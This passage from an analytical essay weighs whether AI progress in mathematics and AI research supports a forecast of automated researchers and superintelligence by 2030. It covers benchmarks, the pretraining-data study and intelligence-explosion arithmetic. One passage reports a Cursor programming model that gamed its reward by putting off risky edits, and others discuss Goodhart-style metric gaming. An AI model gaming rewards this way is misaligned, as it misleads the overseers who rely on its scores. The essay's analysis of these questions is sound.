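He compared the tools to jumping machines let loose at night among cliffs of unknown height. They can jump higher than a person and quickly clear all the low walls, but on any cliff they either reach the top or fall back. Unlike mathematicians, who build on partial results, they cannot hold on halfway up and climb from there.

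The number of problems tried is known for some of the efforts.

| Effort | Problems tried | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, January 2026 | 700 Erdős conjectures | 4, plus forgotten solutions to 9 more |
| Google DeepMind, May 2026 | 353 Erdős problems written in formal logic | 9 |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | Not disclosed at the announcement | 10 results |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | All open Millennium problems, a few other major problems and some easier ones | Navier–Stokes and a version of Euler |

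DeepMind's success rates were about 0.6% and 2.5%, close to Tao's estimate. At a 1% success rate, a company that tried all 652 problems still open on Bloom's list could announce six or seven proofs, and few people would hear about the other 645 or so attempts that failed. Willison complained that few people heard about the failures behind OpenAI's ten results in August.

Selection explains much less about the Millennium problems, because only six were open. If AI had a 2% chance of solving each, the chance of its solving two or more would be about 0.6%, and these problems are far harder than a typical Erdős problem. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), points out that people had named the Riemann hypothesis as a warning sign long in advance. Nobody can therefore say that AI companies picked it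 afterwards because it suited their models. He also notes that a week earlier, forecasters still expected a proof in 2035.

Tao's point about partial progress also soon became outdated. On Navier–Stokes, the agents used their Euler solution and each other's intermediate results, which is close to what he had found missing. OpenAI's researchers arranged some of this, so it is not clear how well the agents would have done it alone.

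AI has changed ordinary mathematical work less than the headlines suggest. According to Epoch AI's *AI in math*, the share of mathematics preprints that acknowledge using AI rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August, but only 6% credited it with a substantial contribution. Tao told Patel that his recent papers would take five times longer without AI, mainly because he now adds more code, pictures and numerical work. He still used pen and paper for the hardest part of a problem.

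### Ord's objection

Toby Ord argues in *Mathematics is Much More than Proof* that proving theorems is only one part of mathematics, and not the most important. Machines took over numerical calculation in the twentieth century and much of algebra in the last 40 years. Proof is next, but mathematicians also decide which questions to ask and occasionally start new fields.

Ord thinks choosing questions is hard because there are so many bad ones. There are about 10¹⁰² possible 60-character lines of text using a set of 50 symbols. A machine that judged one line every microsecond for 100 trillion years would get through only about 3 × 10²⁷. Mathematicians somehow find good questions while looking at almost none of the others.

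He also tries to measure how much of the work lies in finding the question. A yes-or-no question contains all the information in the theorem that answers it except one bit, which is the answer. In that sense, finding the question can be half the work or more. But this measures the length of the statement and ignores how hard it is to prove. For example, the Riemann hypothesis can be stated in one line, but its proof is 17 million lines long.

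His argument about new fields is stronger. He says someone could have explained the main ideas of curved and higher-dimensional geometry to Euclid in an afternoon, yet nobody thought of them for 2,000 years. New fields also make new questions possible, while old ones gradually run out of theorems that are both deep and within reach.

Sanderson's example of Évariste Galois shows why it would be hard to train a model to do this. In the eighteenth century Joseph-Louis Lagrange suspected that symmetry was the key to equations of the fifth degree. About fifty years later Niels Henrik Abel proved that no general formula solves them. Galois went further towards a theory of symmetry itself, but the mathematicians who read his papers rejected them, and he died young in a duel. Joseph Liouville tidied up his notes about twenty years later, and roughly twenty years after that Camille Jordan turned them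 into something like modern group theory, which physicists eventually used to predict quarks. A training process that rewarded solved problems would have rewarded Abel's proof but probably not Galois's work. Tao made a similar point about astronomy, where Copernicus's model was at first less accurate than the one it replaced.

Patel accepts that AI has made more progress in the parts of mathematics that are easy to check, such as finding counterexamples. He replies to Ord that AI solved a Millennium problem anyway, even if it cannot pose deep questions or open up new fields. If AI does lack those abilities, this has held it back much less than one might have expected.

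This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that hard proofs require them, but Ord does not say that they do. He wrote on 23 August, before the Navier–Stokes result, that there was "very little evidence either way" about whether AI could ask good questions, and that it might learn to do so very quickly. Patel quotes a more negative sentence from near the end of the essay. The Millennium problems are also the clearest case of questions that people had already asked. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose Navier–Stokes in 2000, and OpenAI gave its agents the official versions of the question.

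The Riemann proof doesn't yet settle the disagreement. Before it appeared, Sanderson had imagined three ways AI might succeed: by linking existing fields, by building a "new mountain" of theory, or by producing a huge chain of reasoning with no new theory. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio says the proof draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years, which suggests that it links fields on a very large scale. Its length also suggests a good deal of brute effort. If the 17 million lines contain a new theory, mathematicians may need years to find it.

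Whether AI can found new fields of mathematics matters less for Patel's forecast. He thinks mathematicians mostly want understanding, whereas AI companies want methods that work, so solving well-defined problems should be worth more to the companies.

### How far the example carries

The record strongly supports Patel on speed. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof came less than 14 months after its Olympiad gold and eight months after Barreto and Price's solution to problem 728. In mathematics, AI went from the level of a good student to solving a famous problem in about a year. The models of mid-2025 did not look close to that to mathematicians, so the shortcomings of today's models are not a good reason to dismiss an automated AI researcher by 2028.

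Part of that speed may depend on a stock of problems that people built up over decades. In September 2026, in a passage Willison posted, Tao worried that AI was mining good open problems like a nonrenewable resource. If AI cannot find good new ones, progress could slow as the stock runs down, even while the models improve.

Success in mathematics has also been a poor guide to AI's ability elsewhere. Three years before their 2026 interview, Patel asked Sanderson whether an AI that could win Olympiad gold would be AGI. Sanderson expected the medal to be one more benchmark, and he was right. GPT-6 Astra, which Epoch AI ranks first on mathematics, does not lead on software engineering, another field where much of the work can be checked automatically.

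Patel offered Sanderson a reason for such gaps. A field has to be "grindable" as well as checkable, so that a model can make thousands of attempts from the same starting point and learn which differences led to success. It is easy to check whether an AI has ordered the right item from a website, but sites block bots, and building copies of them takes a lot of labour. Someone starting a business or trading on the stock market can't replay the same day. A mathematical problem stays the same on every attempt, and trying it again takes only computing power. AI research comes closer to this than running a business does, but many of its experiments use far more computing power than checking a proof.

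## Whether progress in AI research can be checked as proofs can

Patel thinks AI research suits current models even better than mathematics does, because AI companies want methods that work, while mathematicians mostly want understanding. He also says that deep learning's progress over the last 15 years needed little new theory. A system that can answer thousands of narrow questions would therefore be far more useful to an AI company than to a mathematics department.

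Companies can already express the answers as numbers. In a passage that Willison quotes, Anthropic describes its progress in "compute multipliers". With a multiplier of 4, the company can use 25 units of computing power to train a model that used to take 100, or use 100 to train one that would otherwise have taken 400. Multipliers also compound, so a recipe worth 1.3 and an unrelated one worth 1.2 might together give 1.56. Anthropic expects Claude to discover such recipes entirely by itself.

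Once Lean has verified a proof, the result needs no further testing, whereas a compute multiplier is an estimate for one model size, dataset and test, and the only sure way to find out whether it holds elsewhere is to run another experiment. Sholto Douglas said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2025 that reinforcement learning could give a model expert reliability "given the right feedback loop", and that this had really been demonstrated only in competitive programming and mathematics. Whether AI research is next depends on how good the feedback is in that field.

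### Inventing the transformer earlier

Patel's example is the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. Douglas has a half-finished blog post explaining how someone could have invented it two years before researchers at Google published it in June 2017. Patel takes this as a sign that AI research has many discoveries within easy reach of a system that is very persistent and knows many neighbouring fields.

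Most translation programs of the time read a sentence one word at a time and kept a running summary, which made training slow and let early words fade. Attention gets round this. The model computes three lists of numbers for each token, a query, a key and a value, and combines them as

attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V,

where d is the length of each key. The product QKᵀ scores how relevant every token is to every other, and softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to one. If three tokens score 2, 1 and 0, their weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the model blends their values in those proportions. During training no step has to wait for the previous word, so processors can work on a whole text at once.

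Patel says many researchers saw before 2017 that attention could make training more parallel and carry information across longer sequences. The publication dates support this, though they fit one year before 2017 better than two.

| Ingredient | First published |
|---|---|
| Attention, added to a translation program that still read word by word | September 2014 |
| Repeated attention over stored sentences, with markers for word order | March 2015 |
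| Residual connections, which make much deeper networks trainable | December 2015 |
| Attention between words of the same text | January 2016 |
| Attention with no word-by-word reading, for comparing two sentences | June 2016 |
| Layer normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside a network in a stable range | July 2016 |
| The transformer | June 2017 |

A researcher in June 2015 would also have had to invent residual connections and layer normalisation, or manage with cruder substitutes. All the components were public by July 2016, but nobody published the combination until eleven months later.

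The translation scores in *Attention Is All You Need* were enough to show, without any theory, that its design was an improvement. The paper's largest model scored 28.4 on a standard English–German test, more than two points above the best earlier systems, after three and a half days of training on eight processors. A program that automatically tested designs on translation would have detected the improvement too. As Patel points out, the same design turned out to be very good at predicting text and generating images, although its inventors were trying to beat a translation record.

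People looking back at a discovery can easily overlook the other combinations researchers could have tried. Suppose someone in 2016 had a list of 40 promising components, and the transformer needed a particular six. There are about 3.8 million ways to choose six from 40. Vaswani and colleagues trained their smaller model for 12 hours on eight processors, so testing every choice at that scale would have taken about 370 million processor-hours. Nobody would test them all, so the discovery depends on judging which few hundred are worth testing.

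Near misses are also hard to recognise. When Vaswani and colleagues used a single set of attention weights in each layer instead of several in parallel, the score fell by 0.9 points, nearly half their lead. A searcher with most of the right parts might have seen an unremarkable result and moved on. And people discuss the transformer because it worked. They rarely write about combinations that looked equally natural in 2015 but failed, so one famous example can't show how often such a search would succeed.

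Easier experiments might also change the models themselves very little. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Lambert (2026) predicts that models will be superhuman at engineering large training systems within a few years. He thinks this will make tinkering far easier without making the models "dramatically different in nature", and that good ideas may become much more valuable than good execution. Patel sees the transformer as showing that many good ideas consist of known parts, which is a reasonable answer if models can tell which parts belong together.

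### Held-out loss

The measure that Patel trusts most is held-out loss. For a text of N tokens that the model has not trained on,

L = −(1/N) Σ ln p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁),

where p is the probability the model gives to token xᵢ after reading the tokens before it. Suppose the text has four tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.1. The four terms are 0.69, 1.39, 0.22 and 2.30, so the loss is 1.15. A better recipe that raises the last probability to 0.2 and changes nothing else brings the loss down to 0.98.

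Measuring a trained model's loss takes almost no computation compared with training it. A small experiment might use 10¹⁹ operations, which would take one H100, a standard Nvidia AI processor, about seven hours at a realistic speed. The runs of 10²⁷ operations that Greenblatt expected would be 100 million times larger. Laboratories therefore test recipes on small models and hope that the gains hold for large ones.

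An improvement found in small training runs sometimes doesn't carry over to larger ones, and small tests sometimes miss an improvement that would appear at scale. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that much of the measured gain in efficiency may come from a few algorithmic changes that matter more as training runs grow. An automated researcher working only with small models could discard those changes.

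Developers can easily game held-out loss on purpose, though they are unlikely to do so by accident. If copies of the held-out text slip into the training data, the model can reproduce them. A developer can also add training text that closely resembles the test text, which lowers the loss whether or not the model becomes more capable in general. The loss also depends on how the text is split into tokens, since longer tokens are harder to predict, but researchers can correct for this by measuring loss per character or byte.

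In pretraining, lower loss has been a good guide to general ability as long as the data and the test text stay fixed. It is much less informative about reinforcement learning, which trains models to solve problems rather than predict other people's text. This limits the usefulness of Patel's cleanest measure, because much of the progress of the past two years came from reinforcement learning.

### Games, relativity and open problems

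He offers other measures that do not depend on how developers build the model. One is how fast an AI masters a video game it has never seen. ARC-AGI-3 is close to this measure, since it uses unfamiliar games whose rules players have to work out. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it earlier in 2026, every leading model scored below 1%, according to R&D World, although people could solve every game.

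ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% and used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. That run cost $19,000 and used an adapter that preserves the model's hidden reasoning between steps. With ARC Prize's standard software, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep, Astra scored 62.7% and the run cost $26,000. The adapter may well be the fairer way to test Astra, but the 37-point gap between the two setups is larger than many gaps between models. Companies could also train their models on thousands of similar games, until the test games were no longer really new to them.

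The result complicates Patel's remark that people still differ from AIs in how quickly they pick up a new game, though he may have had larger commercial games in mind. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 went from almost zero to almost perfect within a year, but the model that achieved this still can't edit Patel's videos. Ege Erdil evidently doesn't treat games as a good guide to everything else, since Patel reports that he expects AIs to beat any game on Steam next year but still has a median of 2040 for full automation.

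Another of Patel's measures is how fast an AI that has read nothing written after 1700 could work out general relativity. This would test the invention of new concepts, which Ord thinks proofs leave out. It would be expensive, because a developer would have to pretrain every candidate from scratch. The texts surviving from before 1700 would also make a very small training set. A modern preface, a misdated edition or a researcher's well-meant hint could give the answer away.

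The missing physics is a bigger problem. In 1700 nobody had the equations of electromagnetism, the geometry of curved spaces or the measurements of Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory could not explain. A perfect reasoner might include something like general relativity among many possible theories of gravity, but would have no strong evidence for choosing it. A cutoff around 1910 would be fairer. Even with that cutoff, two recipes that fail both score zero, so a laboratory can't use the test to decide which one to develop further unless someone also grades the intermediate steps.

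Counting solved mathematical problems is more practical. OpenAI's ten results in August cost little to produce, and Lean can check a proof without any information about the model that wrote it. But a company can still make its model look better than it is by choosing problems that suit it, and a model that is good at mathematics may not be good at other work.

Averages across many tests have a similar weakness. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that rank highest on its capabilities index.

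### Wu's objection

Cindy Wu, replying to the essay on X, objected that climbing a metric "involves defining it". Wu argued that someone has to turn fuzzy concepts into formal targets that a model can pursue without gaming them, and that this takes data and practice environments. Wu called it "most of the game of making AGI" and thought Patel had avoided the hard part by saying that AI would automate the data.

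The underlying worry is that a measure tends to become less reliable once people optimise for it (Goodhart's law). Some of this is luck. If a laboratory tries 1,000 recipes that make no real difference, and each measurement has a random error of about 1%, the best recipe will look about 3% better than the average. With a million recipes, the best will look nearly 5% better. Faster research therefore needs more careful checking, but rerunning the best recipes on fresh data exposes this kind of error.

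Rerunning a test does not help when it doesn't measure what it is meant to. Cursor's programming model learned to put off risky edits by asking questions. It would have scored well however often the company repeated the measurement, so someone had to notice the problem and change the reward.

Patel divides Wu's objection into two questions. The first is whether good measures of general progress exist. He points to held-out loss and the other proxies, and adds that a real advance in learning should show up in many places at once, as the transformer and reasoning models did. The second is where the data will come from. He replies that machine-learning researchers have produced most of the improvements in data without being experts in anything else.

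His reply about measures is good but incomplete. A recipe that exploits a flaw in one test is unlikely to exploit unrelated flaws in nine others, and a laboratory can keep some tests hidden until the end. But adding tests does not help with qualities that none of them covers. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Ryan Greenblatt*, Mowshowitz warns that automated research would by default concentrate on what it can measure, which he thinks would make alignment failures worse. Progress could then be uneven, though no less likely to be fast. Unevenness matters here because Patel's forecast requires AIs that match experts in every field.

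### The study of pretraining data

Patel bases the reply about data on a study he commissioned, which Princeton student Jerry Han worked on. By his rough estimate, it used tens of thousands of dollars' worth of computing, perhaps as much as $100,000. The study, the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, covers 2019 to 2025, though Patel gave the end year as 2026 when he described it.

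For each year, the team chose a public recipe for building and training a model, and a public collection of training text. The recipes ran from GPT-2 to OLMo-2. The first text collection was OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The last was UltraFineWeb, whose makers used a trained classifier to pick pages likely to improve a model. The team trained small models on different combinations of recipe and text, using 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ operations for each model, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions.

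At the largest budget, switching from the 2019 data to the 2025 data multiplied compute efficiency by 12.0, and switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe multiplied it by 3.7. Per year, data improved efficiency by a factor of 1.51 and recipes by 1.24.

These gains do not simply multiply. The team estimates that together they are worth a factor of 1.57 a year, or about 15 over six years, whereas multiplying them would give about 44. Adding the newer recipe to the 2025 data would thus bring a further gain of about 1.25 times, and adding the data to the newer recipe would bring about 4 times. Data contributes more on either calculation, but it is hard to say exactly how much of the progress comes from each.

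The study may also understate how much recipes contributed to the largest models. Many innovations mainly kept training from breaking down as models got bigger, which doesn't help small models. The team compares the models of 2019 to sailboats, whose cargo had to be chosen carefully, and today's to container ships, which can carry almost anything useful. Careful data filtering may help a large model much less.

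Patel infers that an automated researcher could do the work behind better data, mainly filtering and generating synthetic text, because machine-learning researchers do that work themselves. In support, Greenblatt told the team that many of the past improvements look like things an AI could find by trial and error, training small models on different selections of text and keeping whichever selection works best.

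The study supports this for filtering but provides little evidence about other kinds of data. Most of the collections were selections from the same archive of web pages, and the team did not test synthetic text or material written by experts, so it could not have found that experts mattered. The benchmarks were also poorly suited to detecting experts' influence. The Pile, a collection that includes medical papers, patents and legal opinions, did much worse than OpenWebText, probably because questions about ordinary English web prose test little of that knowledge.

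Outside experts are more visible in later training. *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, 2026) describes a $10 billion industry that hires specialists to design practice tasks, some for workflows as narrow as cross-border leveraged buyouts, and sells the tasks to AI companies in the thousands.

The choice of benchmarks also bears on Wu's objection. The team ranked its models by benchmark scores because held-out loss on one fixed text would not fairly compare models trained on different data. The two measures did not always agree. A recipe called NeoX did worse than GPT-2 on the benchmarks at the largest budget, yet had better held-out loss on another collection. Noise may explain this. But if better data accounts for most of the progress in pretraining, the measure Patel calls "extremely verifiable" is least straightforward to use for the changes that produced most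 of that progress.

### Two tests of research judgment

No company can run every possible experiment, so an automated researcher would also need research taste, or good judgment about what to try. *TastyBench* separates strategic taste, which includes choosing a problem, from tactical taste, which covers designing experiments and interpreting results. Two tests from 2026 seem at first to give conflicting results about whether models have research taste.

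*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured tactical taste on eight AI research tasks, such as selecting pretraining data and making a model resist adversarial prompts. The model under test describes experiments in words. A separate coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, runs them on a single H100 and reports the results, so the model's own programming skill doesn't affect its score. Each attempt is limited to 40 hours of processor time. The standard for each task is the best attempt by any of 24 human experts, who had the same coding agent and budget. If that attempt took 40 hours to reach a score that a model reaches in 20, the model's multiplier is 2.

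Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Its attempts cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts, including their pay. Among the best models, the multiplier had doubled about every three months since December 2025, but the final scores doubled every 14.6 months, with no sign of speeding up. Models have quickly become better at matching an expert's result cheaply, but have been slower to exceed it.

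This is some of the best evidence for Patel's view that AI research is checkable enough. Jaffe and Sherburn calculated that if the three-month doubling time held in real laboratories, the median date for superintelligence in the AI Futures Project's forecasting model would move from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation. The assumption is a big one because they designed the tasks to give quick, clear feedback on one processor, whereas a laboratory's most important experiments use thousands and may take weeks.

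None of the models' 540 final submissions contained a structural component that was not already in the literature. Most of the stronger ones combined known components, and a few altered one. The experts did no better. Of their submissions, 20% tuned an existing recipe, 72% combined known components and 8% modified one. Forty hours on one processor may be too little for anyone to invent something, and most of what went into the transformer had also been published before. However, the strongest experts began by measuring how much results varied by chance and ignored any improvement smaller than that, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

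One variation tests Wu's objection almost directly. On four tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method and told the models only that a score existed. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. The models built their own tests in almost every run, and Opus 5.0 built better ones, often using public data that matched its guess about the hidden test. With only four tasks, the drop could be chance, and the experts never attempted the harder version. If the drop is real, having to define the metric roughly halved the models' efficiency. That is a substantial loss, but a model whose multiplier doubles every three months would make it up in that time. A sensible researcher could still have guessed the hidden metrics, which is not true of a metric for "general intelligence".

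*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested models' judgment of research by showing them pairs of AI safety proposals and asking which one experienced researchers had preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. Nearly all the other models' results were indistinguishable from chance, including those of Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best on general agent tests.

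The researchers themselves found the task hard. Ten of them, with six months to four years of experience, rated proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. At first they agreed with each other 53% of the time, hardly better than chance. Baig and colleagues had them discuss their disagreements in pairs, then kept only confident judgments and pairs of proposals with clearly different scores.

Noisy labels do not seem to explain the whole gap. Suppose one proposal in each pair is better, and each researcher independently picks it with probability p. Two researchers then agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which equals 77% when p is about 0.87. A model that agrees with such labels 60% of the time would pick the better proposal only about 64% of the time. If the researchers share prejudices, however, the labels partly reflect those prejudices, and a model with better judgment could score lower for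 disagreeing.

Some of the models' errors were crude. Swapping the order of two proposals could change a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 points in a test of only 18 pairs. These faults look fixable, but the near-chance scores of Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol suggest that a model can be strong at other work and still judge proposals poorly.

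The two tests differ mainly in feedback. Opus 5 scored near chance on TASTE but about matched the experts on the four TasteVal tasks, so weaker models in one test can't explain the difference in results. In TasteVal a model can try a mediocre idea, see the score and try something else. In TASTE it has to predict the value of a project that nobody has carried out, in a field where even the finished result may be hard to judge. One of the people behind TASTE drew a similar distinction on the forum LessWrong, separating taste in easy-to-verify research from taste in hard-to-verify research. The commenter doubted that practice on one hard-to-verify benchmark would carry over to others, because models would already be much stronger if it did.

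*Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared research proposals written by AI models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to choose better questions.

For much of AI research, weak judgment about proposals may not matter, because running a small experiment takes less effort than arguing about whether it would work. Judgment matters more for the largest training runs, because a company can afford only a few, each can occupy a data centre for months, and someone has to decide what goes into them before seeing any results.

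## From an automated researcher to superintelligence within a year

If a company builds an AI as good as the best human researchers, Patel's forecast still requires that AI to help produce successors that match the best experts in every field in about a year. He estimates that this would be as large an advance as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-6.

### Six years of progress in one

OpenAI released GPT-3 in mid-2020 and was using GPT-6 by September 2026, so fitting that much progress into one year would require about six times the average pace of those years. METR measured a doubling in pace at Anthropic, but relative to the period from March 2024 to October 2025. The span from GPT-3 to GPT-6 also includes nearly four earlier years, when progress was probably slower, and the faster year since.

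The two figures can be roughly compared by setting the pace in METR's baseline period at 1 and today's pace at 2. If the years before March 2024 also ran at 1, the progress from GPT-3 to GPT-6 equals about seven years at that pace, and the compressed year would have to run 3.6 times as fast as today. If those early years ran at half that pace, the multiple falls to 2.6. Either way, the speed-up METR found is a fair part of the speed-up required. The compressed year would have to average between about 5 and 7 on this scale. To average six, a pace that started the year at 2 and rose by the same percentage every month would have to reach about 13 by the end.

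Better algorithms would have to supply most of the extra progress, because a company can't build six years' worth of data centres in one. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) collects the relevant estimates. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year. Algorithmic efficiency, which rises as models need less compute to reach a given level of ability, has roughly tripled every year. Fourfold growth in compute and threefold growth in efficiency combine to a twelvefold gain a year, or about 3 million over six years. Compute would still grow only fourfold in the compressed year, so algorithms would have to supply the remaining factor of about 750,000. Efficiency would then have to double about twelve times as often as before. If it had already been growing tenfold a year, as a higher estimate suggests, it would have to double nine times as often.

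Patel thinks automated researchers could do something like this because they would work so fast. In a passage Smith quotes from the essay, Patel writes that today's AIs "already do work at about 10 times human speed" and that automated researchers would also work around the clock. A week has 168 hours and a normal working week has 40, so one copy working at 10 times human speed could do the work of 42 people of the same ability. Under Greenblatt's formula, a labor uplift of 42 makes software progress nearly eight times as fast. Making it twelve times as fast would take an uplift of about 96. If extra copies help as little as the square-root rule in Tadepalli's calculation implies, that would require roughly five copies for each researcher replaced.

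By this arithmetic, Patel's one-year estimate is demanding but not absurd. The formula is the weak point, because Greenblatt devised it for laboratories where AI makes people a few times faster, and nobody knows whether it still holds at an uplift of 96.

### Automating research without solving learning first

In December 2025 Patel thought it "super implausible" that AIs without a child's basic learning abilities would discover the algorithm for AGI. He still says that models lack those abilities, but he no longer thinks they need them to discover it. He thinks AI research offers so many measurable targets that a narrow system can do it, and that the learning methods the system finds will then give it the abilities it lacked.

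A system that learns poorly could still design one that learns well, just as evolution, which learns extremely slowly, produced children who learn quickly. In his old objection, Patel assumed that only a good learner could design another, and he was right to drop that assumption.

The change weakens his argument, however. In 2025 he thought an AI as good as the best researchers would already have learned from experience as people do, so it would have been close to AGI when it arrived. He now thinks it can be narrow and so can arrive sooner, which leaves more work for the year that follows.

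The old objection also still partly holds where research requires learning from failure. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes an experiment from the summer of 2026 in which AI agents were given research questions from unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents had to design and run their own studies, and human researchers graded the results. The agents handled the engineering but did not respond to feedback and persisted with approaches that had obviously failed, as Patel would have expected in 2025.

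On TasteVal, by contrast, models see a score after each experiment, and the best model was more efficient than the experts. So Patel's new position is most convincing for research in which results are scored. The search for better ways of learning would meet that condition only if someone first built a good test of learning. Unfamiliar video games and Continual Learning Bench are early attempts at such a test.

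Most of the evidence that changed Patel's mind concerns whether an automated researcher will arrive soon. METR studied well-specified tasks at one company, and the proofs came from one field. Tadepalli makes the same point about METR's report in criticizing the AI Futures Project. That group's forecasting model treats an AI that matches top experts at virtually everything as one more research milestone after a superhuman AI researcher, so any sign of faster research brings both dates forward. Tadepalli finds it plausible that hard-to-check tasks will hold AI back, but has not thought about it enough to take a side.

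Mowshowitz answers that a superhuman AI researcher can build better AIs, "so you quickly end up with" one that can do all white-collar work. He asserts the disputed step without defending it. Patel defends it by pointing out that the transformer and reasoning models proved useful far beyond the problems they were designed for. These examples are evidence that advances in learning carry over to other problems, but Patel already knew about both in December 2025.

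Suppose the events of this autumn raised someone's probability of an automated researcher by the end of 2028 from 30% to 80%. They would still have to put the chance of going from there to superintelligence within a year above 62.5% for this route to make superintelligence by 2030 more likely than not.

### When the loop speeds up and when it fades

Once AIs do the research, the pace depends on whether each gain in their ability makes the next one come sooner. The simplest model is a single equation, which *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) examines in detail:

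rate of increase of A = k × A^r.

A is the efficiency of the AIs, and k sets the starting speed. Each doubling of A takes less time than the one before if r is above 1, the same time if r is 1, and more time if r is below 1.

Two effects determine r when computing power is fixed. More efficient AIs do more research work on the same processors, but this labor has diminishing returns because researchers working at the same time partly duplicate each other. Discoveries also get harder as researchers use up the easy ones. In the standard economic model, r = 1 + λ − β, where λ is the percentage by which progress rises when labor rises by 1%, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The loop speeds up if λ is larger than β.

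In the illustration below, automated researchers achieve their first doubling of efficiency in two months, nearly four times as fast as before. The last column shows how long they would need for the 750,000-fold gain (about 19.5 doublings) in Patel's year.

| Value of r | Each doubling, compared with the last | Gain after six months | Gain after a year | Time to a 750,000-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
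| 1.3 | 19% shorter | 16-fold | More than 750,000-fold | 10.5 months |
| 1.0 | The same | 8-fold | 64-fold | 39 months |
| 0.7 | 23% longer | 6-fold | 18-fold | 41 years |

After six months the three cases still look fairly similar, and someone inside the company might have trouble telling them apart. After a year they are very different. Even the fading case is remarkable by ordinary standards, since an 18-fold gain used to take more than two and a half years, but it falls far short of what Patel describes.

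A large enough initial jump could make up for a loop that doesn't accelerate. With r at 1, researchers who doubled efficiency every 19 days would finish in a year. With r at 0.7, the first doubling would have to take about a day and a half to finish in the same time. Patel's forecast could therefore hold without a self-accelerating loop, as long as progress slows very gradually.

In the accelerating case, the nineteenth doubling takes about a day and a half and efficiency becomes infinite before the eleventh month is over, so the case can't hold all the way to the end. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* traces such results to the equation's omission of generation time, which is how long one trip around the loop takes. Developers have to train and test a new system before it can improve the next, and they can't shorten that time to nothing. If no doubling could take less than a month,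 the accelerating case would need about 21 months. A single trip could bring more than one doubling, so slow training runs don't rule out fast progress, but they do make a one-year deadline much harder to meet.

Greater efficiency also does not necessarily produce greater intelligence. A company could use a 750,000-fold efficiency gain to run far more copies of the same AI, but a million competent researchers are not the same as one superintelligence. It could also use the gain to train a much more capable model, which is what Patel has in mind.

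### Estimates of the loop's present strength

Cunningham and colleagues, a group of nine economists, tried to work out whether today's AI speeds up research enough for the loop to sustain itself. They measure AI ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, where, by their figures, doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points. In the past, developers have needed roughly twice the research effort after each doubling to keep efficiency growing at the same percentage rate. So for the loop to sustain itself, a gain of 4.5 points has to make research about twice as productive, or 15% more productive per point.

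Cunningham and colleagues estimate from engineers' reported productivity gains that the actual figure has been around 9% per point since coding agents arrived. At that rate, 4.5 points make research only about 1.5 times as productive, and the company has to get the rest by hiring people and buying chips. Without those additions, the loop would fade. But the calculation is rough, the gain per point seems to have been rising, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. In a July note for METR (2026), two of them listed several ways an acceleration might fizzle out, including shortages of data and compute, but didn't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming.

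The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam is more sceptical in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026). He expects incredibly fast progress compared with almost any other technology, but thinks the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. The figures from Cunningham and colleagues imply a factor of only about 1.7. Naam's chart links to their model, so the difference presumably comes from the data he used with it. The estimates differ too much to settle the question.

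According to Smith, Naam also argued that OpenAI's data show AI automating only short pieces of research, that returns are diminishing, and that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more money and compute. Naam saw no sign that progress was accelerating, but METR reported an acceleration less than six weeks later, which removes that part of his argument, at least for Anthropic. His point about diminishing returns still holds. Smith reports that the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas also found that AI progress had accelerated while each unit of progress required more research spending, and concluded that ideas in the field are probably getting harder to find.

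A more basic reply to Naam is that the loop should get stronger as AI takes over more of the work. Today, better models speed up only the part of research that AI does. Cunningham and colleagues offer a way to estimate the effect. Their sources imply that improving a model by one index point is equivalent to running 15–30% more copies of the old one. If running AI researchers takes half of a company's research spending, a one-point gain raises its total research effort by about 7.5–15%.

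To reach the 15% threshold, AI labor would have to account for about half of research spending on the most favourable figure and all of it on the least favourable, which would leave nothing for experiments. Full automation could therefore push the loop past the threshold, but might not. The 15–30% range also comes from a 2023 study of models that developers have long since replaced.

### A limited supply of experiments

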